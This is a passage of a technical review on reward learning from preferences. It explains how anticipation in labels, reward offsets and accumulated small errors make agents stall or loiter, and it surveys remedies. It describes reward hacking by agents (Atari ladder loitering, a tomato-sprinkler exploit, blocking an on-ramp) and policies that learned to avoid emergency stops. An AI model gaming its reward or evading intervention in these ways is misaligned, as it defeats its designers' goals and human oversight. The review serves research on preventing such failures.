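They also fitted a more flexible model, with free weights on the reward inside the clip, the value of the final state and the value of the starting state. Its loss was slightly lower still, at 0.55. With the weight on reward scaled to 1, the final state's value had a weight of 0.94 and the starting state's value had a weight of −0.53. Those two weights would be 0 and 0 under partial return, 1 and −1 under regret, and 1 and 0 under the bootstrapped return computed with correct values. The workers were thus about halfway between regret and the bootstrapped return.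 The weight of 0.94 matters for the problem of waiting because it means that people gave the value of a clip's final state almost as much weight as the reward inside the clip.

Reward functions learned from all 1,812 choices led to nearly optimal driving with both the regret model and the partial return model. With small subsets of 18 to 90 choices, the regret model led to nearly optimal driving more often. The difference was much larger after the removal of pairs containing a clip that ended early, at the destination or a sheep. On a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best possible driving scores 1, the regret model still reached 0.999, but the partial return model fell to −12.7.

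This collapse happens because the remaining pairs could not determine the reward's zero point under the partial-return model. The fit could then turn the penalty for each move into a small reward, and an agent rewarded for every move avoids the destination. A learned reward can therefore make an agent put off finishing even if nobody anticipated anything. The regret model avoids the problem because adding a constant to every step's reward changes which moves are best, and so which choices the model predicts.

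Knox and colleagues tested the effect of clip length only with synthetic choices, on 30 random grids and with clips of 1 to 20 steps. Longer clips clearly helped the partial return model when the choices were free of noise and helped it somewhat when they were noisy, but made little difference to the regret model. At 20 steps without noise, the two models did about equally well. Each model learned from choices it had generated itself, so the test does not measure how clip length affects conflation.

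Longer clips should still reduce the conflation, because the value of the final state counts only once per clip, while the rewards inside the clip keep adding up. If both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, there is no future reward left to anticipate, so partial return and regret predict the same choices. But a person then has to watch the whole task twice to give one answer, and so gives fewer answers per hour.

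### How little conflation it takes

Anticipation in the labels might seem harmless, since it makes a reward denser and points the agent in the right direction. Marklund and colleagues set out to find when it does harm. They say that a learned reward r̂ conflates reward and value if, for some constants k and c > 0 and some β between 0 and 1 (but not 0 itself),

$$c\,\hat{r}(s) + k = (1-\beta)\,r(s) + \beta\,V_*(s)$$

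The constants allow for shifting and rescaling, which do not change the ranking of policies by average reward. The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the learned reward is simply the value function. (The task here never ends, so V_* measures how much more the best policy collects from a given state than its long-run average would give.)

The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. When it tries to leave, it reaches an intermediate state with a small probability ε and otherwise stays where it is. In the intermediate state, each step has a reward of −1, and the agent can either stay or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state.

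Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. Leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average, so a full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.186 per step. An agent that stays in the intermediate state averages −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Suppose the learned reward gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1, because raters can see that the goal comes next. A full cycle earns 21, or about 0.206 per step. Staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step, almost five times as much. An agent that maximises this learned reward will therefore stay there forever and get the worst possible true reward.

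A reward of +1 corresponds to a degree of conflation, β, of about 10%. Under the formulas for this example, staying becomes the better choice once β passes about 6%. The threshold is roughly 1/M + ε, so less conflation is enough to make the agent stay when the final reward is larger and rarer. With M = 200 and ε = 0.004, 1% is enough. Marklund and colleagues' first theorem shows that in this three-state task, for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, a large enough M and a small enough ε make the agent stay in the intermediate state, with an average true reward of −1.

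Whether the agent waits depends partly on the size of the final reward, which comparisons convey poorly. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a person gives the same label when comparing a reward of 10 with 11 as when comparing 10 with 100. If the learned reward for the goal is 5 instead of 20, any reward above about 0.05 in the intermediate state will keep the agent there, whereas with a goal reward of 20 it would have to exceed about 0.2.

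A second theorem shows that standard reward learning can produce complete conflation. It assumes that people choose by bootstrapped return but the reward function is fitted using partial return. Each clip is a single step, and both clips in a pair start in the same state. The starting state's reward is therefore the same in both, so people choose by the value of the second state. The fitted function has to reproduce these choices with its reward for that state. With unlimited data and enough pairs to link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

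In almost any version of the three-state task, a reward learned this way makes the agent stay in the intermediate state. With ε = 0.01, the agent stays there whenever M is above about 1.01. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value, but the first theorem implies that a mixture can be enough to make the agent wait.

According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is vulnerable if it has high-reward states that the agent cannot visit often, and high-value states with below-average reward where the agent can stay indefinitely. Opening a drawer has both properties if the episode ends at success, because the agent can open the drawer only once but can hover at the handle for the whole episode. A walking task has neither, which is why conflation did little harm in most of Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks. Marklund and colleagues proved that standard reward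 learning can produce conflation in any environment with finitely many states, but they proved the resulting harm only for the three-state task. They also expect their exact definition to be too strict for real learned rewards.

Rewarding an agent for changes in the learned score removes its incentive to stay in the intermediate state. Suppose the score is 0 in the common state, 1 in the intermediate state and 20 at the goal. An agent that stays in the intermediate state earns nothing because its score doesn't change. An agent that completes a cycle earns 1, then 19, then −20 when it returns to the start, for a total of 0. To prefer moving on, the agent needs some signal of success, such as a separate reward of 20 for reaching the goal.

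| Average reward per step | Stay in the intermediate state | Keep moving |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | 0.186 |
| Level of the learned score | 1 | 0.206 |
| Change in the learned score | 0 | 0 |
| Change in the score, plus 20 at the goal | 0 | 0.196 |

Many training setups start a new episode after success and don't subtract the drop in score on returning to the start from the agent's reward. Moving on then earns 0.196 even without a separate success reward, but only if the score correctly identifies the goal state.

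### The Atari agents

Marklund and colleagues cite Ibarz and colleagues' Atari agents as a case of conflation in practice. In each of nine games, the agent first learned to imitate three to nine episodes recorded by an expert game tester. It then trained for 50 million steps on a reward function fitted to comparisons of 25-step clips. The researchers tried the full schedule of 6,800 labels and reduced schedules of 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. In most runs, a program supplied the labels by comparing the points scored in each clip. Human contractors labelled a smaller number of runs.

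Agents trained with both comparisons and demonstrations beat agents trained by imitation alone in seven of the nine games. Without demonstrations, the agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. An agent that never reaches a reward produces clips without points, so the program labels many of the pairs as ties and the reward function has little to learn from. This explains the failure in those two games, rather than conflation.

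Human labels did better than the program's only in BeamRider, and they did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors had instructions to judge only the outcome visible in the clips, but their labels favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Ibarz and colleagues had expected such preferences to help in games that need a lot of exploration. Instead, the preferences created what they call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

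The pits may be a result of conflation, since the annotators rewarded the agent for heading somewhere. The reward function received only four consecutive screen images, not the agent's actions, so it had to attach the annotators' approval of a good move to what was on the screen. But Ibarz and colleagues also found other faults in the human labels. Between 5% and 10% of the labels were mistakes, which did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge. In that game the annotators also penalised deaths, which the score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they put hitting the ball ahead of scoring points, so the agent could sometimes benefit from dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. The experiment did not separate the effects of these faults from the effect of anticipation.

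The frozen reward functions, which agents exploited in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, are a different case. Ibarz and colleagues took each function from the best run of its game and trained a new agent on it. Although the function was fully trained from the start, this did not work significantly better in any game than updating the function during training.

Marklund and colleagues report that in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent stays on the top rung of a ladder it must pass on the way to the key. In Private Eye, it walks left and right below a window where a suspect is hiding. It sometimes jumps at the suspect and misses, but they treat a reward for nearly catching the suspect as a separate fault. Both games fit the two properties. For example, the agent can stay on the ladder indefinitely, while rewards such as the key are hard to get again.

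They attribute conflation to human anticipation, but a human probably did not label the clips that led to the ladder behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues do not mention a ladder in their text, but their videos of exploited loopholes accompany the experiment with frozen reward functions. Those functions came from the best of several runs. Only one run per game used human labels, so the frozen functions almost certainly came from the program's labels. The program compared only the points scored inside each clip, so its labels followed the partial-return model exactly.

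Ibarz and colleagues attribute the waiting to imprecise timing in the learned rewards. Each label applies to all 25 steps of a clip. If the agent usually reaches the top of the ladder shortly before it scores, the reward model can assign some of the reward for scoring to the ladder and still predict most labels correctly. The total reward over a long stretch of normal play is still about right, but an agent that stops on the ladder collects the early part repeatedly.

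Automatic labels may have contributed. In some runs, the program also paired the agent's early clips with random clips from the expert's demonstrations and always labeled the expert's clip as better. A clip of the expert climbing a ladder would then rank above a clip of the agent, even if neither clip included any scoring. Ibarz and colleagues do not say whether the frozen functions came from these runs.

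Either way, the agent received learned reward for a step on the way to the points, so the behaviour still looks like conflation. But the right remedy depends on the cause. If the reward was badly timed, a better model of human choice would not have got the agent off the ladder.

### What the remedies have achieved

The most direct remedy for anticipation in human labels is to replace the model of how people choose. In the delivery game, the regret model needed fewer human choices than the partial-return model to produce good driving. But fitting the regret model requires the optimal values under each candidate reward, and these change whenever the reward changes. Knox and colleagues approximated them with a library of 70 policies prepared in advance. Fitting was still slower and less stable than with partial return, even though the reward had only six parameters. They left larger tasks and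 neural networks for later work.

Marklund and Van Roy fit the reward and the person's value estimate together. They proved that this recovers the right goals under two assumptions, even if the futures the person imagines are wrong. Some reward function must capture the person's preferences over whole futures, and the person must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it. They tested the method on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated people who wanted the robot in the same corner. One believed that the robot could walk through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The method recovered the same reward from both people.

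The grid model needed about 15,000 comparisons, however, to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is more than twice what Ibarz and colleagues used for an Atari game, although a neural network can generalise between similar states, which the grid model could not do. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the value of that state then cancels out of the comparison. None of the comparisons in this study came from real raters.

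Another possibility is to keep the standard fit and change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Showing people the calculated partial return or regret of each clip brought their choices close to the intended model, but this requires knowing the true reward in advance. Training people to apply a model also worked well in the domain where they had trained, but in a new domain their choices no longer conformed to one of the models, perhaps because the session was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects for some models in some settings.

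If people learned to judge only what happens inside a clip, the standard fit would no longer confuse value with reward. But on a long task most short clips contain no reward, so raters would have to call most pairs a tie, as happened with the program's labels in Montezuma's Revenge. Raters' anticipation of later reward creates the incentive to wait, but it also makes their comparisons informative before the agent has ever succeeded. Removing it from the labels therefore leaves the agent with a sparse reward. The bootstrapped-return model avoids this loss in principle by keeping the anticipation in a separate value estimate.

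Demonstrations help with sparse rewards because they take the agent to places it would not find alone. With demonstrations and automatic labels, Ibarz and colleagues' agents reached about 3,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye, while agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. The expert averaged 33,220 and 72,415. An agent trained on the true score with the same demonstrations reached only 4,640 in Montezuma's Revenge, so the learned reward does not explain most of the remaining gap to the expert in that game. In Private Eye, the agent did much worse with ordinary comparisons and no automatic labels than with imitation alone.

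Continued feedback during training has worked best against loopholes. Once an exploit becomes common, it appears in the clips, and the annotator can mark it as worse than real play. Ibarz and colleagues still saw temporary drops in score while the learned reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but the agents recovered. However, the reward pits formed under the same procedure, with contractors labelling new clips about every six hours. New labels can correct a reward function that misjudges unfamiliar behaviour, but they do not help if annotators keep judging clips by where the agent seems to be heading, because each round then adds more labels with the same bias.

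## How small reward errors add up over long episodes

A learned reward function can make an agent stall even if raters judge every clip without anticipating what comes next. Every fitted function has some error, and that error enters the agent's total reward at each step. Over a thousand-step episode, an error too small to notice in a two-second clip can add up to more than the reward for finishing.

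### The basic bound

Suppose the learned reward differs from the true reward by at most e at every step, and an episode has at most H steps. Then the learned return of any policy differs from its true return by at most He. Let J be the true expected return and Ĵ the learned one. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward and π̂ the best under the learned reward. The true return that an agent loses by optimising the learned reward splits into three parts:

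$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \left[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\right] + \left[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\right] + \left[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\right]$$

Each outer bracket is at most He. The middle bracket is never positive, because no policy has a higher learned return than π̂, so the loss is at most 2He. *Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data* (2026) uses this standard split for policies that decide which measurements to take before making a prediction. With discounting, the errors add up to at most e/(1 − γ), so the loss is at most 2e/(1 − γ). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 gives distant rewards more weight but also raises this bound from 200e to 2,000e.

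The bound of 2He cannot be lowered without further assumptions. For example, one route of H steps might have a true reward of e at each step and another −e. A learned reward of 0 on both routes is never wrong by more than e, but it scores them equally, and an agent that takes the worse one loses 2He.

Most errors do much less damage. If every episode lasts exactly 1,000 steps, adding 0.002 to the reward at each step raises every return by 2 and doesn't change the ranking of policies. Independent random errors also partly cancel. If their typical size is 0.01, they add up to about 0.3 over 1,000 steps, compared with 10 if they were all in the same direction. But when an agent stands still, the reward function gets nearly the same input at every step, so it makes nearly the same error a thousand times. Training also steers the agent toward places where the error is positive.

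Some reward errors barely affect training because the agent rarely encounters them. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified language-model setting in which each output gets a single reward. They proved that wrong rewards have a negligible effect when the initial policy rarely produces the outputs concerned. However, the proof requires the initial probability of those outputs to shrink exponentially with training time, so it gives little assurance about long runs. They also proved that some errors help. An output with a mediocre true reward can stall training for an arbitrarily long time if the policy already produces it often, and scoring that output too low can speed up learning. The size of an error therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much it harms training.

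### Loitering for 0.002 a step

Small errors do the most harm when the agent can influence how long the episode lasts. Suppose success gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and a competent agent succeeds at step 200. Otherwise the episode ends at step 1,000. All other true rewards are zero, and the agent doesn't discount. The learned reward is 0.002 too high at every step. Under this learned reward, finishing at step 200 earns 1 + 200 × 0.002 = 1.4, while waiting until the limit earns 1,000 × 0.002 = 2.0. An agent choosing between the two will wait and lose the whole true return of 1. The bound allows a loss of up to 2 × 1,000 × 0.002 = 4.

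An error in the other direction can also do harm if the agent can fail quickly. In the table below, the agent can also end the episode by crashing at step 10, which gives a true return of 0.

| Error at every step | Finish at step 200 | Loiter for 1,000 steps | Crash at step 10 | Highest learned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.002 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.02 | Loiter |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Finish |
| −0.002 | 0.6 | −2.0 | −0.02 | Finish |
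| −0.006 | −0.2 | −6.0 | −0.06 | Crash |

Loitering beats finishing once the error exceeds 1/800, or 0.00125. With a limit of 10,000 steps, an error of about 0.0001 is enough. Discounting raises the threshold because it reduces the weight of distant errors as well as distant rewards. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.01, but success is then worth only 0.14 to the agent at the start, which makes it harder to learn. With γ = 0.999, the threshold is about 0.0018, so an error of 0.002 again makes the agent loiter.

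### Why comparisons don't fix the offset

The usual comparisons, between clips of equal length, do not determine the reward's zero point, so collecting more of them or making them more accurate would not remove this error. The zero point then depends on incidental details, such as how the engineer initialises and rescales the network.

Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues both rescaled the reward to an average of zero. This sets the offset by convention, but not necessarily at a safe value. Every state that scores above the average in the data gets a positive reward. If the data include many clips of the gripper far from the drawer, hovering at the handle will get a positive reward too.

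Researchers first studied the effect of the offset closely in imitation learning. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a classifier learns to tell the agent's behaviour from a demonstrator's, and the algorithm turns the classifier's output into a reward. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) identified a hidden bias in such rewards. The algorithm implicitly gives zero reward after an episode ends. According to *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), rewards that are always positive therefore make the agent prolong episodes, and always-negative rewards make it end them as soon as possible.

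*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a test for this bias with only three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or it can enter the third and end the episode. In one version every step has a true reward of +1, so the agent should keep going, and in the other every step has a true reward of −1, so it should end the episode. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the +1 version but did worse than random in the −1 version. Another implementation succeeded with −1 and failed with +1. A benchmark with only one kind of task could therefore make a biased algorithm look good.

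Hand-written rewards have the same problem. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) discusses giving a reward for ventilator-free days at every step instead of only at the end. This would typically make an agent prefer longer episodes, which here means more time on the ventilator. The study's reward avoids this because it falls to zero as the episode approaches the maximum length. A survival reward would not fall this way, so the study describes it as unsuitable for use at every step.

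Ending an episode can change behaviour even when the ending itself carries zero reward. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) trains policies with an expert who can press an emergency stop. When a stop counted as the end of the episode, the policy lost all later reward. It therefore learned to avoid stops above all else, even with no penalty for them, and its success rate collapsed. The remedy was to treat a stop as a truncation, where data collection ends but the learning algorithm still counts the estimated value of the next state.

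A constant reward at each step is sometimes useful because it discourages bad endings. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, normally gets this reward until it falls, so falling loses it the rest. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) trained the robot without separate episodes. After a fall, the simulator reset the robot and training continued. The constant then hardly affected the average reward, and the robot's returns stayed below 1,000. Replacing the constant with a penalty of 500 for each fall made this training work as well as training with separate episodes. The explicit penalty also makes clear which ending the designer wants to prevent.

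For tasks with a definite goal, robotics engineers commonly make the offset negative. *VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard sparse reward as −1 for each step before success and a small bonus, such as 5, for success. With this reward, an error of 0.002 cannot make loitering worthwhile. But a large negative offset is risky if the agent can end an episode by failing, as in the last row of the table. For tasks that never end, an algorithm can subtract the average reward as it learns. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that this made performance insensitive to a constant offset.

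### When the learned function is an advantage

The question of whether an agent seeks or avoids the end of an episode also arises when raters judge the quality of each decision, as the regret model assumes. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that the standard method, when fitted to such raters' choices between clips, learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which the agent then treats as a reward. This happens because the regret model bases the probability of choosing a clip on the sum of the optimal advantages in it, and the standard formula has the same form, with rewards in place of advantages.

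This mistake is harmless if the approximation is exact. The best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so the agent gets the highest possible total, 0, only by choosing a best action each time. The discount factor doesn't change which policy is best. The function is also easy to learn from, because it has the same form as a reward shaped with the optimal value function.

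An approximation of the advantage function is riskier, especially in long tasks, where one wasted step barely lowers the true total reward. Suppose each step in the loitering task has a true reward of −0.001. The exact advantage is then 0 for the right move and −0.001 for waiting. If the fitted function is 0.002 too high everywhere, the right move earns 0.002 and waiting earns 0.001. An agent that loiters for 1,000 steps then earns 1.0, while one that finishes in 200 earns only 0.4.

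Knox and colleagues predicted the effect of small reward errors from loops, which are stretches of behaviour that begin and end in the same state. The simplest loop is standing still. Without discounting or a time limit, if any loop has a positive total reward, the agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating it, so it will never end the episode. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the episode to avoid further losses.

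To test the prediction, the researchers simulated regret-based choices in 90 small grid worlds and used the learned function in two ways. One agent took the highest-scoring action in each state, so adding a constant to every score would not affect its choices. The other was trained with the function as its reward. They varied the number of choices, the clip length and the noise in the labels across 1,080 runs. The two agents performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the highest total reward around any loop correctly predicted which agent did better. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

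The harm was uncommon in these small worlds, but the study doesn't explain what makes the best loop positive. An engineer with a large neural network can't check every loop in advance.

Including the finished state in the comparisons solves this problem. After an episode ends, the clip continues with dummy steps whose reward is fixed at zero. Suppose one clip has three perfect moves, and another has one perfect move into the goal followed by two dummy steps. Neither contains any regret, so a rater who judges by regret chooses each half the time. If the fitted function gives b for a perfect move, the clips total 3b and b, and the fit can match the even split only if b is zero. Comparisons like this one therefore determine the offset. When the researchers removed clips that ended early from the delivery game, the partial-return fit failed because it no longer had these comparisons.

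In 30 random grid worlds, adding such steps moved the score of the best action in each state closer to zero, though not all the way. Knox and colleagues report a large effect when the learned function was used as a reward. They also warn that an arbitrary bias toward or away from ending the episode often remains.

Kostrikov and colleagues handled the same problem in imitation learning by learning a reward for the finished state that follows the end of an episode. As *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) explains, the agent then stays in that state forever, so the return from the last step includes the discounted sum of the learned rewards there. With γ = 0.99, a learned reward of 0.1 in the finished state makes ending the episode worth an extra 9.9. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* objects that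 a single finished state gives every ending the same extra reward. For example, a robot would get the same extra reward for breaking a drawer as for opening it. Potential-based shaping needs similar care. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned potential does not automatically meet the condition on end states, so the engineer has to impose it.

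### Low average error is not enough

The bound of 2He uses the largest error anywhere, but engineers usually measure the average error on data like the training data, which can be small even when the error in a rare state is large. If hovering at one particular angle makes up 0.1% of the training steps, an error of 1 there raises the average error by only 0.001. But an agent that settles at that angle receives a reward that is off by 1 at every step.

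Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low expected error in the learned reward guarantees that the optimised policy loses little true reward. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward function with that error can produce a bad policy. How low the error must be depends on how rarely the data include states the agent might reach. They also showed that similar problems persist when training penalises the agent for departing from a reference policy, as is common with language models.

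Another approach is to reduce the estimated return of policies that the data cover poorly. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a bound for such a pessimistic method in a single-step setting. The bound depends on how well the data cover the best policy, not the policy the optimiser finds. Good coverage of the best policy is hard to get in a long task, because an agent that has never finished the task produces no data about finishing it, but demonstrations can supply that data.

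A learned reward function can also match the true reward for the wrong reason. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained one on an expert's moves in a simple grid world, where the true reward was 1 for reaching a goal block and 0 otherwise. The learned reward closely matched the true reward on those moves. In a modified world with the same goal, the learned reward was about 0 when the agent reached the goal, and it would have led the agent to an object that destroyed the goal.

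In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether a reward function used to train one agent could train another, following the same procedure as Ibarz and colleagues' test with frozen Atari rewards. One set of experiments used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with 2,000 synthetic comparisons of 50-step clips. They varied the original agent's training from one million to eight million steps but kept the number of comparisons the same.

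Training the original HalfCheetah agent for longer improved its performance, but a new agent trained on the resulting reward function did worse. Nearly all the clips from the eight-million-step run showed good running, while the one-million-step data covered a wider range of behaviour. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward function overfitted to good running and gave poor guidance to an untrained agent. A constant offset in the reward can't explain the result, because HalfCheetah's episodes all have the same length.

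The researchers did not see the same effect of practice in a small grid world, where the original agent either found the best policy or explored too little for reward learning to work. Gaps in the data did clear harm in another grid world, which had two rooms joined by a narrow opening and rewarded the agent for staying in one of them. The original agents seldom left that room, so few clips covered the other, and the fitted networks sometimes wrongly gave high rewards to places there. Some new agents did better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five separately trained networks, every new agent did at least as well as its original. The networks rarely made the same mistake, so averaging reduced the false rewards.

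Missing data can also lead an agent to avoid a good state. Freire and colleagues describe an agent that first reaches a high-reward state halfway through training. The reward function has no training data for that state, so its score there is essentially random and likely to be lower than that of a familiar, moderately good state. The agent then learns to avoid the new state, so no clips of it are collected to correct the score. Taking a random action 10% of the time while collecting clips made the results more stable. A bonus for unfamiliar behaviour helped the agent find a single correct path of ten moves, but hurt performance on two tasks with large state spaces.

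### Repairing a hand-written reward

If fitting a whole reward function leaves so much undetermined, an engineer can instead start from an imperfect hand-written reward and learn only a correction. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call this method Preference-Based Reward Repair, or PBRR. The reward for a step is

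$$\hat r(s, a, s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s')$$

where r̂_proxy is the programmer's formula, or proxy, and g is a neural network that starts at zero. In each round, the method trains an agent on the current reward. It then compares whole episodes from this agent with episodes from a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few demonstrations. A rater says which episode in each pair is better, and the method refits g to all the choices so far.

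The fitting procedure changes the proxy as little as it can. Write g(τ) for the discounted total correction over an episode τ. Let D⁺ be the pairs that the original proxy ranks as the rater does, and D⁻ the other pairs. The procedure minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\left[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\right] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2$$

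The first term is the usual loss for matching the rater's choices. The second keeps the correction near zero where the proxy was already right. The third applies where the proxy was wrong, and discourages changes to the better episode's reward, so the procedure mostly lowers the reward of the worse one. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as the number of pairs in D⁺ grows. Although Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do not present it this way, the penalties should also keep the offset near the programmer's choice, because adding a constant to g would increase the penalties without improving the match to the rater's choices.

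A small example shows how one comparison can be enough. An agent chooses among four outcomes, and the reference policy always picks C.

| Outcome | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 4 |
| D | 8 | 9 |

The agent first picks A, but the rater prefers C. The correction lowers A below C and leaves the others unchanged, so the agent next picks D, the best outcome. The agent would still stop at D if B had a true reward of 20, because the rater and the proxy both rank D above C and so no further correction follows. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved that once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes noiseless, regret-based choices over every relevant pair of episodes, and it does not guarantee the best policy.

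They tested PBRR on four tasks with proxies known to cause reward hacking.

| Task | Steps per episode | Fault in the proxy | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 100 | Pays for standing at a sprinkler that makes tomatoes look watered | Stays at the sprinkler |
| Motorway traffic | 300 | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Blocks the on-ramp |
| Pandemic rules | 192 | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when few people are infected |
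| Insulin dosing | 5,760 | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the patient's expense |

After two rounds of feedback, PBRR beat every alternative in three tasks and tied with the best of them in the traffic task. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch, keeping the agent close to the reference policy, and learning a correction without PBRR's loss. By the end, PBRR matched or beat all of them in every task. It also beat its reference policy each time, and a randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well.

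In the tomato task, a reward function learned from scratch stalled the agent even though raters compared whole episodes. After 1,800 comparisons, the learned function gave a positive score for entering any cell with a tomato, because raters always preferred episodes that visited more of those cells. The true reward is given only for the first visit, so the agent stayed in one tomato cell and collected the learned reward repeatedly.

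Learning a correction was not enough. Under a version of the standard method that used no comparisons with the reference policy, the agent kept going to the sprinkler. Episodes in which it watered tomatoes on the way were better, so the correction raised the reward in that part of the grid, and the agent never explored the rest. Without its two penalty terms, PBRR raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, and the agent copied that policy instead of looking for a better one.

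The repaired rewards also trained new agents well in the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, so they did not show the weakness that McKinney and colleagues found. With longer training, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task. The insulin task has by far the longest episodes, which fits the idea that small remaining errors add up, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of episode length.

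A program supplied all the labels in these tests by comparing true returns, with some noise. Doubling the noise reduced performance in the tomato task. Human raters would also have to judge very long episodes, and one round of the pandemic task took 6,241 comparisons, nearly as many as Ibarz and colleagues' full schedule of short clips. PBRR did not reach near-optimal performance in the tomato task when the proxy was a random neural network, and the researchers suggest learning from scratch when no informative proxy exists.

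## When the reward is right and the agent still stalls

An agent can stall even if its reward is exactly right, because long tasks are hard for the learning algorithm. If a robot hovers at a drawer handle, for example, the algorithm may be discounting later rewards until they hardly count or estimating their value badly, or the robot may never have reached them.

### Discounting

A reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.00004 of its weight at a discount factor of γ = 0.99, and about 0.37 at γ = 0.999. This difference can decide whether the agent moves at all. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps and finishing it gives a reward of 1. Each step of movement carries a penalty of 0.0001 for motor effort, and standing still carries none. Finishing the task yields 0.9 in total, so the agent should start moving. But at γ = 0.99 the discounted penalties add up to 0.01 and the discounted reward is only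 0.00004, so the best policy is to stand still. At γ = 0.999 the penalties add up to 0.06 and the reward is 0.37, so moving is better. With these penalties, an agent with γ = 0.99 won't pursue any goal more than about 460 steps away.

Frequent rewards don't remove the problem. In *Exploring Long-Horizon Reasoning with Deep RL in Combinatorially Hard Tasks*, Li, Vaezipoor and colleagues gave a simulated robot one point for each zone it visited, and it had to reach every zone before that zone's timer ran out. The points came often enough that it needed no special exploration. An agent trained with PPO at γ = 0.99 went for the easy points and quickly failed, while one trained without discounting went straight to the two zones that were about to time out.

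Ordinary PPO tends to be unstable without discounting. Li and colleagues suggest this is because returns over a long horizon vary so much that their average is hard to estimate. Their undiscounted agent predicted both the mean and the variance of the return, and it did at least as well as ordinary PPO at any discount factor. With a learned reward, a higher discount factor also lets errors in the reward add up over more steps.

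### Errors in the value estimate

Many algorithms estimate values by bootstrapping, which means that they update one estimate using another. Q-learning, for example, moves Q(s, a) toward the target

$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1}, a)$$

If the estimate for the next state is wrong, the target is wrong too, and the error spreads to the state before it, then to the one before that. Suppose each update adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction and there is no discounting. The estimate 1,000 steps before the goal is then off by 10. The algorithm can shorten this chain by adding up n observed rewards before it relies on an estimate:

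$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^{i} r_{t+i} + \gamma^{n} \max_{a} Q(s_{t+n}, a)$$

With n = 50, that state is only 20 updates from the goal. If each update adds the same error as before, the total error is 0.2.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this explanation on a simulated combination lock. The lock is a long row of states. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end. The reward was exact, the agent did not discount, and the training data covered every state and action, so any failure had to come from the learning algorithm.

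DQN is a standard form of Q-learning with a neural network. As the locks grew from 256 to 4,096 states, the success rate of its one-step version fell faster than that of its 64-step version. The one-step version's value estimates were also much further from the true values, and the error grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

However, the two versions had similar training losses, so an engineer who watched only the loss would have seen nothing wrong. The loss measures how closely each estimate matches its target, and a chain of wrong estimates can be consistent with each other.

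### Exploration

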